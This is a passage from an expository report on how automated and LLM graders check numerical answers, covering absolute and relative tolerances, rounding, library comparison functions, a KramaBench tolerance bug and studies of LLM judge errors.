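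Numerical checks can also leave errors in the answer key. Another sample problem asks for the first two terms of an expansion of

I(x) = ∫ ln(xt²) cos(t³) dt, from t = 1 to t = x

for large x. The solution integrates by parts twice and stops. Its formula behaves like −0.1604 ln x, where the coefficient is −sin(1)/3 + 2cos(1)/9. But ln(xt²) is ln x + 2 ln t, so the true coefficient of ln x is the integral of cos(t³) from 1 to infinity, which is about −0.1584. Each further integration by parts would have added another term in ln x from the lower limit, t = 1, so stopping after two steps leaves the coefficient 1.3% off. A plot of the formula against the integral could easily hide such a small error. Under ~, a response with the correct coefficient is right and the reference answer is wrong.

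In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went back to an LLM grader after finding that HARDMath's automatic scorer treated 1/20 and 0.05 as different answers. They regraded the responses with GPT-5.5, allowing it to reason first, and added human review. Full credit required a final answer that was correct "up to mathematical equivalence", and a response could get half credit for giving only one of two requested asymptotes. This standard fixes the decimal problem but doesn't separate equality from ~ and Θ. Because people also reviewed the grades, the scores don't show how accurate GPT-5.5 would have been alone.

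### Proving a bound

O-Forge, the tool that Khaitan and Ganesh built, proves asymptotic inequalities instead of sampling values. A language model proposes how to split the domain into regions. Mathematica, a computer algebra system, then tries to prove f ≤ C · g in each region, with values of C up to 10,000. One of their examples is

xy = O(x log x + e^y), for x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0

With natural logarithms, the tool splits the domain at y = 2 log x. If y is at most 2 log x, then xy is at most 2x log x. If y is larger, then x is less than e^(y/2), and y is always less than e^(y/2), so xy is less than e^y. The inequality therefore holds with C = 2. If log meant base 10, the inequality would still hold by the same argument, with C = 4.61, because changing the base only multiplies the logarithm by a constant.

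A grader could use O-Forge's method, although O-Forge is not itself a grader. Proving f = O(g) and g = O(f) establishes f = Θ(g), and the result doesn't depend on a choice of test values. The method doesn't establish f ~ g, which requires f/g to have a limit of 1, not just to be bounded by some constant C. A failed proof doesn't show that the inequality is false, so a grader should treat it as inconclusive. Khaitan and Ganesh add that Mathematica produces no proof that another program could check, so users have to trust it.

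### Whether anyone has measured ln and log errors

The closest measurement is for Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker. Xu and colleagues estimate that 38.5% of the roughly 226,000 answers it rejected were correct, but that figure covers every kind of difference, from wording to notation, and doesn't show how many involved logarithms.

The studies of LLM graders discussed earlier sort errors by answer type, subject or broad cause, so their figures can't be turned into an error rate for logarithms. GPT-4o's remark about "a different coefficient" shows that an LLM grader can confuse a constant factor with a difference in growth, but this is a single case with no logarithm. A useful test would include pairs from every row of the table and state the required relation in each question. It would also need both valid and invalid swaps, since a grader that accepted everything would otherwise get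 a perfect score.

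## Absolute error, relative error and significant figures

Many answers in science and engineering are decimals, and two correct calculations rarely agree to the last digit, so a grader needs a tolerance. "Within 1%" means within 1% of the reference answer, so it allows the same deviation as "within 0.01" only when that answer is 1 or −1. The two tolerances can look the same because 1% is 0.01 as a number.

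### Four measures of agreement

Let r be the reference answer and c the candidate answer.

- The absolute error is |c − r|, in the units of the quantity.
- The relative error is |c − r| / |r|, which has no units and often appears as a percentage.
- c and r agree to d decimal places if they give the same number when rounded to the nearest multiple of 10^(−d).
- c and r agree to s significant figures if they give the same number when rounded to s significant figures. For a number x with 10^k ≤ |x| < 10^(k+1), this means rounding to the nearest multiple of 10^(k−s+1).

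For example, 12,345 lies between 10⁴ and 10⁵, so k is 4. Rounding it to two significant figures means rounding to the nearest thousand, which gives 12,000.

With a tolerance t, an absolute test accepts c if |c − r| ≤ t, and a relative test accepts it if |c − r| ≤ t · |r|. The table shows the measures for some made-up answers.

| Reference | Candidate | Absolute error | Relative error | Within 1% | Misread as "within 0.01" | Same to 1 decimal place | Same to 2 significant figures |
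|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.004 | 0.004 | 0.08% | Accept | Accept | Yes | Yes |
| 0.0012 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 50% | Reject | Accept | Yes | No |
| 12,345 | 12,350 | 5 | 0.04% | Accept | Reject | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 2% | Reject | Reject | Yes | Yes |
| 2.451 | 2.449 | 0.002 | 0.08% | Accept | Accept | No | No |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | Undefined | Reject | Accept | Yes | No |

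Misreading "within 1%" as "within 0.01" makes the test too lenient for references below 1 and too strict for references above 1. For a reference of 0.0012, the correct range is 0.001188 to 0.001212. The misreading widens it to −0.0088 to 0.0112, so an answer with the wrong sign can pass. For a reference of 12,345, the correct range is about 12,222 to 12,468, and the misreading narrows it to 12,344.99 to 12,345.01.

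Software developers also confuse absolute and relative error. The `is-approx` testing function in the Raku programming language compares two numbers. zoffixznet reported in *is-approx calculates relative tolerance, instead of absolute* that the function's specification and documentation described the tolerance as absolute, but its algorithm treated it as relative.

Some homework systems, such as the online mathematics system WeBWorK, make the question's author choose between an absolute and a relative tolerance. UBC Wiki's *WeBWorK/Problem Authoring Templates/Numeric Tolerance* gives an example where the correct answer is 42. An absolute tolerance of 0.5 accepts answers between 41.5 and 42.5, while a relative tolerance of 0.1 accepts those between 37.8 and 46.2. An author who wants an uneven range, such as 10% below to 20% above, has to write a custom check.

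STACK, the university assessment system, has separate tests called NumRelative and NumAbsolute. According to STACK's *Numerical answer tests*, both have a default tolerance of 0.05, which means 5% in NumRelative and 0.05 units in NumAbsolute. At that tolerance, if the reference answer is 42, NumRelative accepts answers between 39.9 and 44.1, while NumAbsolute accepts only those between 41.95 and 42.05.

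### Which value goes in the denominator

A percentage difference is incomplete without saying what it is a percentage of. The difference between 0.0012 and 0.0018 is 50% of the smaller number, 33% of the larger and 40% of their mean. *PEP 485* (Barker, 2015), the proposal that added an approximate comparison function to Python, lists these options and uses 10 and 9 as an example. With a 10% tolerance, the pair passes if the tolerance is scaled by the larger number, which allows a difference of 1, but fails if it is scaled by the smaller, which allows only 0.9.

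To compute relative error, a grader should divide the difference between the candidate answer and the reference answer by the reference. Barker explains that a one-sided test like this is appropriate for checking whether a computed value is within some percentage of a known one. It also applies the same accepted range to every candidate, whereas dividing by the candidate allows larger answers a larger error. With a reference of 100 and a tolerance of 50%, dividing by the reference accepts answers up to 150, but dividing by the candidate accepts answers up to 200.

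Whether the allowance is based on the larger or the smaller number matters much less at small tolerances. For a tolerance t, the two allowances differ by at most t² times the larger number, which is 0.01% of that number when t is 1%.

The denominator of the relative error also needs absolute value signs. If a program calculates |c − r| / r for a candidate answer c and the reference answer r is −5, the result is never positive, so every candidate passes. If it tests |c − r| ≤ t · r, where t is the tolerance, the right-hand side is negative and every candidate fails, including the correct answer, −5.

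A grading program also needs a rule for errors exactly equal to the tolerance. Such an error passes in STACK's relative test, but not in its absolute test or in WeBWorK. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also change the result. STACK accepts 1.05 for 1 at a tolerance of 5%, according to the test cases in its *NumRelative*, but the Python expression `abs(1.05 - 1) <= 0.05` is false because the computer stores 1.05 as a slightly larger number.

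### Zero, tiny quantities and whole numbers

A relative tolerance allows no deviation when the reference is zero, since any percentage of zero is zero. Suppose a question asks for the sine of π, and a model calculates it in Python and reports 1.22 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true value is 0 and the difference is rounding error, but a relative test rejects the answer at any tolerance. If the answer key instead stores Python's result of 1.22 × 10⁻¹⁶, an answer of exactly 0 has a relative error of 100%.

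An absolute test works well when the correct answer is zero but fails when it is very small. A 3-picofarad capacitor has a capacitance of 3 × 10⁻¹² farads. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the answer is in farads, an answer of 0 passes, and so does one a billion times too large. The same tolerance would be strict if the answer were in picofarads. An absolute tolerance therefore needs a unit, and a grader that converts the answers to another unit must convert the tolerance too.

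Relative tests work well for very large and very small measurements. STACK accepts 1.05 × 10³³ when the correct answer is 10³³ and 1.05 × 10⁻³³ when it is 10⁻³³, but rejects 1.06 × 10³³ and 1.06 × 10⁻³³.

Relative tests are unsuitable for exact whole numbers, such as counts, primes and numbers of arrangements, which need an exact comparison. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, an answer that is off by one passes whenever the correct value is above 10,000. For example, the smallest prime above 10,000 is 10,007, but 10,008 also passes even though it is divisible by 2. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ only moves the problem to numbers above a million.

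### Temperatures, pH, decibels and percentages

Multiplying both answers by the same factor, as when converting metres to kilometres, doesn't change the relative error. Adding a constant to both changes the relative error but not the absolute error. Converting Celsius to kelvins adds 273.15, so an answer can be within 1% in kelvins but not in Celsius.

If the reference is 20 °C and the candidate is 21 °C, the relative error is 5%. In kelvins, the same temperatures are 293.15 and 294.15, so the relative error is 0.34%. A test with a 1% tolerance rejects the answer in Celsius but accepts it in kelvins. If the reference is 0 °C, the relative error in Celsius is undefined because the calculation divides by zero.

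Kelvin is the better scale for relative error because its zero is physically meaningful, but a relative tolerance in kelvin can still be far too loose. Normal body temperature is about 37 °C, or 310.15 K. One percent of that is 3.1 K, so a 1% tolerance would accept 40 °C, a high fever. An absolute tolerance in degrees is easier to interpret and accepts the same answers on both scales.

Ignoring a correction for strong solutions, pH is −log₁₀ of the hydrogen ion concentration in moles per litre, so an absolute error in pH corresponds to a ratio of concentrations. An error of 0.01 changes the concentration by about 2.3%, whatever the pH. With a relative tolerance, the allowed error in concentration depends on the pH. A tolerance of 1% allows an error of 0.07 at pH 7, so the concentration can be up to 17% too high, but at pH 1 it can be only 2.3% too high. At pH 0, which describes a strong acid,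 the tolerance allows no error.

Decibels work the same way. A power level in decibels is ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio. An answer of 63 dB when the correct value is 60 dB has a relative error of only 5% but represents twice the power. A gain of 0 dB is an ordinary answer, meaning that the output power equals the input power, but a relative test would allow no deviation from it.

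When the correct answer is itself a percentage, "within 1%" can be read in two ways. For an interest rate of 4%, a relative tolerance of 1% accepts 3.96% to 4.04%, while a tolerance of one percentage point accepts 3% to 5%. An answer of 4.5% passes only the second, because it is half a percentage point too high but has a relative error of 12.5%. If the answer key stores the rate as 0.04, "within 0.01" means within one percentage point, so a grader that reads the tolerance this way may not be making a mistake. The key has to specify whether the tolerance is relative or in percentage points.

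### Rounding boundaries and written digits

Two almost identical answers can become different numbers when rounded. To one decimal place, 2.449 rounds to 2.4 and 2.451 rounds to 2.5, although they differ by only 0.002. But 2.451 and 2.549 both round to 2.5, although they differ by 0.098, 49 times as much. Similarly, the numbers in the row for 12,345 and 12,350 agree to two significant figures, but to three they become 12,300 and 12,400 under the usual rounding rules.

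One way to avoid the boundary is to round the difference instead of the answers. Python's testing library does this with `assertAlmostEqual`, which subtracts one number from the other, rounds the result to a given number of decimal places (seven by default) and compares it with zero. At one decimal place it accepts 2.449 for 2.451, because 0.002 rounds to 0.0. Barker points out that the test is purely absolute, so it also accepts almost any pair of tiny numbers.

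Rounding twice can produce a wrong answer. The square root of 6 is 2.4495 to four decimal places, so to one decimal place it is 2.4. A model that rounds it to 2.45 and then rounds again may get 2.5. A grader can catch this if the answer key stores the unrounded value. A correctly rounded answer must be within 0.05 of that value, which is half a unit in the answer's last digit. The error is 0.0495 for 2.4 and 0.0505 for 2.5. If the key stores only 2.45, both answers are exactly 0.05 away and the grader can't tell which is correct.

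Significant figures are only loosely related to relative error, because the largest relative rounding error depends on a number's leading digits. Rounding to three significant figures changes a number near 100 by at most about 0.5%, but a number near 999 by at most about 0.05%, so "correct to three significant figures" doesn't translate into a single percentage. In general, the largest relative error from rounding to s significant figures is between 0.5 × 10^(−s) and 0.5 × 10^(1−s).

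A request for two decimal places can also refer to how the answer is written, separately from its accuracy. In that case, 12.30 has the required form and 12.3 does not, although the values are equal. A checker that turns the answer into a floating-point number before counting its digits loses the final zero, so STACK requires its digit-counting tests to use exactly what the student typed.

The number of significant figures isn't always clear from how a number is written. The number 0.0010 has two and 1.00 × 10³ has three, but 100 could have one, two or three. STACK offers a strict test, which examines only the written form, and a more liberal one, which accepts 100 for any of the three and also checks the value. The liberal test lets a teacher set the numbers of written and accurate digits separately, for example by asking for four figures but requiring only three to be correct, which allows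 an error in the last place.

### Combining absolute and relative tolerances

Relative tests fail at zero and absolute tests fail on tiny quantities, so many programs use both. Python and NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work in Python, each have a function called `isclose`, but their formulas differ. Python's *math* documentation gives the test as

|a − b| ≤ max(rel_tol · max(|a|, |b|), abs_tol)

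with defaults of rel_tol = 10⁻⁹ and abs_tol = 0. NumPy uses

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

with defaults of rtol = 10⁻⁵ and atol = 10⁻⁸.

Python's `isclose` scales the relative tolerance by the larger number, while NumPy's scales it by the second, which it treats as the reference. Swapping the arguments can therefore change NumPy's result but not Python's. With a relative tolerance of 5% and no absolute tolerance, NumPy returns false for `isclose(105.2, 100)` and true for `isclose(100, 105.2)`. Python returns true for both, so it is slightly too lenient for a developer who wants "within 5% of the reference".

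The defaults also lead to different verdicts.

| Candidate | Reference | Python default | NumPy default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000000001 | 1 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.333333 | 1/3 | Reject | Accept |
| 100,001 | 100,000 | Reject | Accept |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Reject | Accept |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | Reject | Accept |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0 | Reject | Reject |

NumPy's documentation warns that its default absolute tolerance is unsuitable for numbers much smaller than one, and gives the pair 10⁻⁹ and 2 × 10⁻⁹ as an example. The charge of an electron is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs in size, and Planck's constant is about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. With the default settings, NumPy treats the numerical values of these two constants as close to each other and to zero.

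Python's default avoids this error but rejects every nonzero answer when the reference is zero. Barker chose it deliberately because no absolute tolerance suits every problem, and a failed comparison with zero prompts the programmer to choose one, while a test that passes by accident may go unnoticed. This is a good argument for software testing, where someone investigates failures, but a weaker one for grading, since a benchmark may produce thousands of rejections that nobody reads. A grader that uses Python's function needs to set an absolute tolerance for every question whose reference could be zero.

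Taking the larger of two tolerances is the same as accepting an answer that passes either test. Adding them, as NumPy does, allows a larger deviation. At a reference value of 0.001, NumPy's default absolute and relative tolerances each allow a deviation of 10⁻⁸, so their sum allows twice that. The absolute tolerance is negligible for much larger reference values, and the relative tolerance is negligible for much smaller ones.

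*TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Earth-system data, sets the tolerances separately for each number in an answer. Its rule-based checker uses

allowed deviation = max(absolute tolerance, relative tolerance · |reference|, floor)

where the floor is a minimum chosen for that field. As a made-up example, suppose the absolute tolerance for rainfall is 1 mm, the relative tolerance is 5% and the floor is below 1 mm. The checker would then allow 1 mm for a month without rain and 12 mm for a month with 240 mm.

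Barker also considered applying the absolute tolerance only if one of the numbers is exactly zero. He rejected this design for Python because 10⁻¹⁰ could then be close to 0 but not to 10⁻¹¹. That inconsistency matters less in grading, where each question has a fixed reference. The design would still fail if the answer key and the candidate answer both contained rounding errors in place of zero, such as 1.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ and −2.45 × 10⁻¹⁶.

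Even a combined tolerance can be too strict and too lenient at the same time if normal rounding error varies between inputs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) tested this on GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. For one historical bug, a tolerance test both failed the faulty version and passed the corrected one on only 1 of 200 inputs. It also raised 101 false alarms on the corrected version. The paper's own method, numoracle, detected the bug on 128 of the inputs. These tests compared software output, not graded answers, but the same problem could arise if a grader applies one tolerance to questions with very different calculations.

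### The KramaBench bug

A badly chosen absolute tolerance affected *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that analyse data. Its 104 tasks require a system to find the right files in a large collection, clean the data and calculate an answer. A rule-based checker compares numerical answers with the reference answers.

According to a bug report about the benchmark's code, its pass-or-fail measure accepted an approximate number if any one of these conditions held:

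- the relative error was below 10⁻⁶
- the absolute error was below 10⁻⁶
- the absolute error was below 10⁻⁴ times the larger of the two magnitudes

Three of the astronomy tasks have reference answers of around 10⁻¹³. Any two numbers of that size differ by far less than 10⁻⁶, so the absolute condition accepted all of these examples:

| Reference | Candidate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.95 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.02 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.9% |
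| 4.638 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.05 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.9% |
| 1.211 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.161 × 10⁻¹³ | 161% |

The bug report lists the last error as 796%, but the two numbers give 161%, which makes the answer 2.6 times the reference. It should fail with either error. Answers of 0 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ should also fail, but the condition accepts both, even though the second is about four million times too large.

The report estimates that the bug raises the scores of affected systems by one to three percentage points. The three affected tasks, out of 104, are worth at most 2.9 points overall, but they make up a quarter of the 12 astronomy tasks. The bug can also bias comparisons between systems, although the report argues that it doesn't because the same rule applies to every system. A system that gets all three tasks wrong can gain the full 2.9 points, while one that solves them gains nothing. Before comparing two published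 success rates, it is worth checking that both came from the same version of this test.

The simplest proposed fix is to delete the absolute condition. This would reject all three examples, but it would also reject an exact match of 0 with 0 unless the code handles zero separately, because the remaining conditions require the error to be strictly below a limit that is itself 0 in that case. The report's alternative keeps the relative condition and limits the absolute error to the larger of 10⁻⁴ · |r| and 10⁻¹⁵. This accepts 0 for 0 and rejects the three examples, although for the smallest reference the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ still allows an error of about 0.8%.

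Lai and colleagues describe a different score for approximate numbers, 1/(1 + relative error), which gives partial credit and sets no condition on absolute error. *OGDA* (2026), which tests data-analysis agents on KramaBench, also scores these answers by relative error. The formula from Lai and colleagues would give 3.161 × 10⁻¹³ a score of 0.38 instead of full credit. But it would give an answer of 0 a score of 0.5 for every nonzero reference, because the relative error would be 1.

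## How LLM graders misapply a numerical tolerance

To apply a tolerance, an LLM grader has to find it, decide whether it is absolute or relative, calculate the error and return the verdict that follows. The table shows five ways this can fail, using a made-up example in which the reference answer is 480 ohms and the candidate answer is 470 ohms. The absolute error is therefore 10 ohms, and the relative error is about 2.08%.

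| Failure | Answer key | What the grader does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tolerance stated | 480 ohms | Chooses its own tolerance | Undetermined |
| Ambiguous tolerance | 480 ohms, within 5 | Guesses between 5 ohms and 5% | Reject if 5 ohms, accept if 5% |
| Wrong kind of tolerance | 480 ohms, within 5 ohms | Allows 5%, which is 24 ohms, and accepts | Reject |
| Wrong arithmetic | 480 ohms, within 2% | Calculates an error of 1.8% and accepts | Reject |
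| Rule set aside | 480 ohms, within 2% | Calculates 2.08%, calls it close enough and accepts | Reject |

A missing or ambiguous tolerance is a fault in the answer key that a better grader can't fix. Misreading the tolerance, making an arithmetic mistake and ignoring the rule all lead to the same wrong verdict, so the only way to tell which one happened is to read the grader's working.

### No tolerance stated

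A study from Durham University, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested graders without giving them a tolerance. Five models marked GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions, most worth one or two marks, from British school exams and university physics textbooks. Three people marked the same answers using only the question and the reference answer, and the mark most of them gave counted as correct.

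Each model marked the answers with no solution to refer to, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately false one. The prompts that included a solution told the model to compare the answer with that solution and mark strictly, but also to credit other correct methods. The models returned a whole-number mark with no explanation. The table shows the average marking error as a share of the available marks.

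| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |

For comparison, the individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 5.1% on average.

Giving the graders the correct solution reduced the average error of every grader, but it did not reduce every kind of error. The number of answers that received full marks from all five models but zero from the human markers fell from 13 to 2. The opposite error, in which all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks, rose from 9 cases to 12.

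One of the 13 wrongly accepted answers gave the force on the bottom of a swimming pool as 4,198,320 newtons. The correct value is 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, almost seven times as large, because it includes atmospheric pressure. Another gave 2.76 kg as the mass of water a man would have to evaporate to lose a certain amount of energy, while the textbook's answer was 2.59 kg. Using water's latent heat at its boiling point instead of at body temperature would produce about this difference of 6.6%, which is outside a 5% tolerance but within a 10% tolerance.

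The main example of a wrongly rejected answer comes from a question about two sports fields, one 100 metres long and the other 100 yards. It asks which is longer and by how many yards. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards, and GPT-3.5 calculated 9.361, which is more precise and rounds to 9.4. All five grading models gave GPT-3.5's answer zero. The study attributes such rejections to the models rigidly requiring an exact match.

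That explanation may not fit this case, because the study discusses the case among the nine rejections made without a solution, when the models were not given 9.4. The paper also doesn't print GPT-3.5's full response, so something else in it might have led to the rejection.

### Why a reference answer fixes one error and not the other

A grader needs both a reference answer r and a tolerance t, and giving it the reference answer doesn't specify t. If the reference force on the pool is 2.8 × 10⁷ newtons, any sensible tolerance rules out an answer of 4,198,320. When an answer is close to its reference, as 9.361 is in another problem, the verdict depends on t, and a grader told to be strict may set t to zero.

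The Durham study gives a similar explanation. Wrong answers often look plausible until the grader has a reference number to compare them with. The reference doesn't help with correct answers that the grader rejects for being rounded or worded differently, and it can make the grader stricter about those differences.

The rise from 9 to 12 is only three questions, though, and not all of these cases involve a tolerance. Some involve rough estimates, such as how many books fit in a library, or explanations in unexpected wording. LLM graders also misjudged estimation questions in Omni-MATH-2. More broadly, across the 652 answers that human graders gave full marks, the average share of marks that the five models withheld rose from 7.9% without a solution to 8.4% with one.

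The instruction to be strict could also explain both increases, because it was given together with the solution. The results therefore show that the correct solution did not reduce wrongful rejections, but they do not show that it caused more of them.

It also did not remove every disagreement over numbers. All five models accepted a force of 5,882 newtons when the solution gave 5.76 × 10³, a difference of 2.1%. The human markers gave the answer zero, and the study describes the answer's derivation as flawed. The number alone would pass under a 5% tolerance but not a 1% tolerance, and the prompt specified neither.

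DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by doubling the main number, changing its sign or changing it by a factor of ten. On the 652 answers that humans had given full marks, the models then withheld about 29% to 60% of the marks on average. In five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer.

These rejections are partly due to the prompt, which told the models to compare each answer with the solution. No ordinary tolerance would have prevented them, because if the false reference is, for example, twice the true value, a correct answer has a relative error of 50%.

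The Durham study also tested a way to decide which marks a person should check. When the models worked without a solution, the 20% of questions on which they disagreed most contained 59% of the total marking error. But if all five models wrongly reject an answer, such as 9.361 yards, there is no disagreement, so a person would probably never check it.

Graders can't choose a suitable tolerance from the numbers alone. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests how well models calculate, includes a question about the balance of a $50,000 deposit after 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. The correct balance is $53,892.27. Three models answered $53,908.65, $53,906.50 and $53,890.45, which are all within 0.04% of it. All three would pass with a tolerance of 0.1%, but they fail because the benchmark requires a match to the cent. That is reasonable for a bank balance, but an equally strict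 rule would reject an answer of 9.361 when the reference answer is 9.4, a relative error of 0.4%.

### Four readings of "1 decimal place"

Stating a tolerance doesn't help much if the wording is ambiguous. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a science benchmark from OpenAI. Its Olympiad part has 100 public questions written by former olympiad medallists and national team coaches. The grader, GPT-5, receives the question, the reference answer and the attempted answer, and reasons before giving a verdict.

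The prompt tells the grader to accept a number "within 1 decimal place rounding of the reference answer" and gives the example 6.69 ≈ 6.7. The phrase has at least four plausible meanings:

- **Same first decimal:** the two numbers are the same when rounded to one decimal place.
- **Within 0.1:** they differ by at most one unit in the first decimal place.
- **Scientific notation:** they are the same when written in scientific notation with one decimal place, which means two significant figures.
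- **One digit fewer:** the candidate may be the reference rounded to one digit fewer.

The table shows which answers each reading accepts, leaving aside how to round a number exactly on a boundary.

| Reading | Reference 6.69 | Reference 0.0123 | Reference 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same first decimal | 6.65 to 6.75 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Within 0.1 | 6.59 to 6.79 | −0.0877 to 0.1123 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
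| Scientific notation | 6.65 to 6.75 | 0.0115 to 0.0125 | 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 3.25 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One digit fewer | 6.69 or 6.7 | 0.0123 or 0.012 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ or 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

All four readings accept 6.7 for 6.69, so the example doesn't show which one the developers meant. For numbers between 1 and 10, one decimal place is the same precision as two significant figures, so the first and third readings give the same range for 6.69.

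The readings give very different results for smaller numbers. If the reference is 0.0123, an answer of 0.045 is more than three times the reference, but it passes under the first two readings. If a question asked for the charge of an alpha particle, the reference would be 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and a model that confused the particle with a proton would answer 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. This answer would pass under the first two readings, as would zero and a negative charge. All of these would fail under the other two.

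The effect of an absolute tolerance also depends on the unit. An energy of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules is about 2.0 electronvolts, so "within 0.1" accepts almost any answer in joules but only 1.9 to 2.1 in electronvolts. The prompt includes an instruction to account for units, but doesn't specify whether the grader should convert them before or after applying the tolerance.

The same two readings are too strict for large numbers. If the reference for the speed of light is 299,792 kilometres per second, a grader using either one rejects the usual rounded value of 300,000. A grader using the scientific-notation reading accepts it because both numbers round to 3.0 × 10⁵.

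The scientific-notation reading gives the most sensible results overall, but it isn't the most natural meaning of "1 decimal place". GPT-5 probably wouldn't accept zero as the charge of an alpha particle, since it can reason about the question first. But it would then be using its own judgement instead of the written rule, and another grader might judge differently.

Wang and colleagues don't report how accurately GPT-5 graded numerical answers. They averaged each model's Olympiad score over 20 runs, which reduces random variation but not errors that a grader would repeat in every run by misreading the rule. The ambiguity affects only questions with numerical answers. Other questions in the benchmark ask for formulas, compounds or phrases.

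### Absolute read as relative

A grader may also misread a clearly stated tolerance. Suppose the reference answer is 300 kelvins, the tolerance is 0.5 kelvins, and the candidate answer is 301.2 kelvins. The absolute error is 1.2 kelvins, so the grader should reject the candidate. If it reads the tolerance as 0.5%, it allows an error of 1.5 kelvins and accepts the candidate.

If a grader reads "within t units" as "within t%", the allowed error changes from t to t · |r| / 100, where r is the reference answer. This makes the test too lenient when |r| is above 100 and too strict when it is below 100. For example, if the reference is 20 °C and the tolerance is 0.5 degrees, the grader allows an error of only 0.1 degrees and rejects a correct answer of 20.3 °C.

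There is only weak evidence that LLM graders confuse absolute and relative tolerances. The Durham study describes tolerance errors but doesn't count them by type, and its prompt contained no tolerance that a model could misread. The wording of the FrontierScience prompt could lead to the confusion, but neither study documents a case of it, so they can't show how often it happens.

A large audit of physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question either. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 rejected answers from four benchmarks and attributed 95 of the rejections to grader errors, 143 to flawed questions or reference answers, and only 12 to mistakes by the model being tested.

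Of the 95 grader errors, 88 came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based checkers. The other seven came from Humanity's Last Exam, which uses an LLM grader, and UGPhysics, which uses both an LLM grader and a rule-based checker. In the 120 rejected answers from these last two benchmarks, the reviewers also found 104 flawed questions or references.

These figures suggest that wrong rejections by a recent LLM grader are uncommon compared with faults in the benchmark. But Ansari and colleagues put all grader errors in one category, so their figures don't show how many involved a tolerance. They also audited only rejected answers, so they would have missed the error if a grader read 0.5 kelvins as 0.5% and accepted 301.2.

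### Wrong arithmetic

A grader can choose the right formula and still calculate the wrong result. Suppose the tolerance is 2%, the reference is 0.0482 and the candidate is 0.0470. The absolute error is 0.0012 and the relative error is about 2.5%, so the answer should fail. If the grader misplaces the decimal point and gets 0.25%, it will accept the answer.

A small arithmetic slip changes the verdict only when the error is close to the tolerance. Calculating 1.9% instead of 2.08% changes the verdict on the 470-ohm answer, while calculating 2.4% instead of 2.5% has no effect. A misplaced decimal point or a lost minus sign can change the verdict on answers much further from the tolerance.

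The errors described earlier, a miscalculated fraction in Levine and colleagues' study and a lost minus sign in Feng and colleagues' grader, came from converting answers, not from calculating a tolerance. Running code removes most calculation errors if the grader enters the right numbers.

The Durham study can't show how common arithmetic errors are because its models returned only a mark. A model that gave 9.361 a zero may have miscalculated the length in yards, or it may have calculated the length correctly but required an exact match.

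### A correct calculation, then the wrong verdict

Graders can also do the calculation correctly and then disregard the result. The clearest example comes from checking citations, not from grading answers. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to compare 1,453 citations with passages from the cited papers, and to label each citation as correct or assign it to one of nine error categories. One category was "numeric error", which the prompt defined as altering a key numerical value.

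In one case, the cited passage reported 1,593 annotations in a new dataset and 1,315 in an older one. The citation claimed that the new dataset had 300 more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated the difference as 278, but labelled the citation correct because 300 was "a reasonable approximation". The human annotators had labelled it a numeric error.

The relative error is 22/278, or about 7.9%, so the claim should fail at a 5% tolerance and pass at 10%. The prompt gave no tolerance, so the model did not violate one. It treated rounding as outside the definition of a numeric error. That is somewhat defensible, since 278 rounds to 300 at one significant figure. But the citation gave 300 without "about", and the definition made no exception for rounded values.

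In another case where a model noticed a discrepancy but dismissed it, a citation had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen 3.6 Plus called this a minor typo and labelled the citation correct, even though the prompt had a category for exactly this kind of substitution.

Single cases don't show how often this happens. With reasoning enabled, the eight models had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.87 on numeric errors, so they caught most of the altered numbers. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors involved a correct calculation. It is also unclear whether a model would be as lenient if the prompt set a 5% limit.

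An answer key can allow for judgement, for example by accepting values that "round reasonably" to the reference. But if the key sets a limit of 2%, a grader that accepts an answer with a 2.08% error because it is close has effectively changed the limit. The grader may then reject another answer with the same error.

### Altered answers that went unnoticed

In the citation case, the model detected the discrepancy but treated it as acceptable. A grader can also fail to detect a wrong number. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* on 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. They changed each final answer to a nearby wrong number, for example by adding one or two, swapping two digits or changing a single digit.

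Three models judged each solution three times, and the majority verdict counted. The prompt gave them the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and asked for an evaluation with a strong emphasis on the reasoning.

In another version, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the wrong number throughout the solution, so that the reasoning appeared to support it. The table shows how often each model accepted each version.

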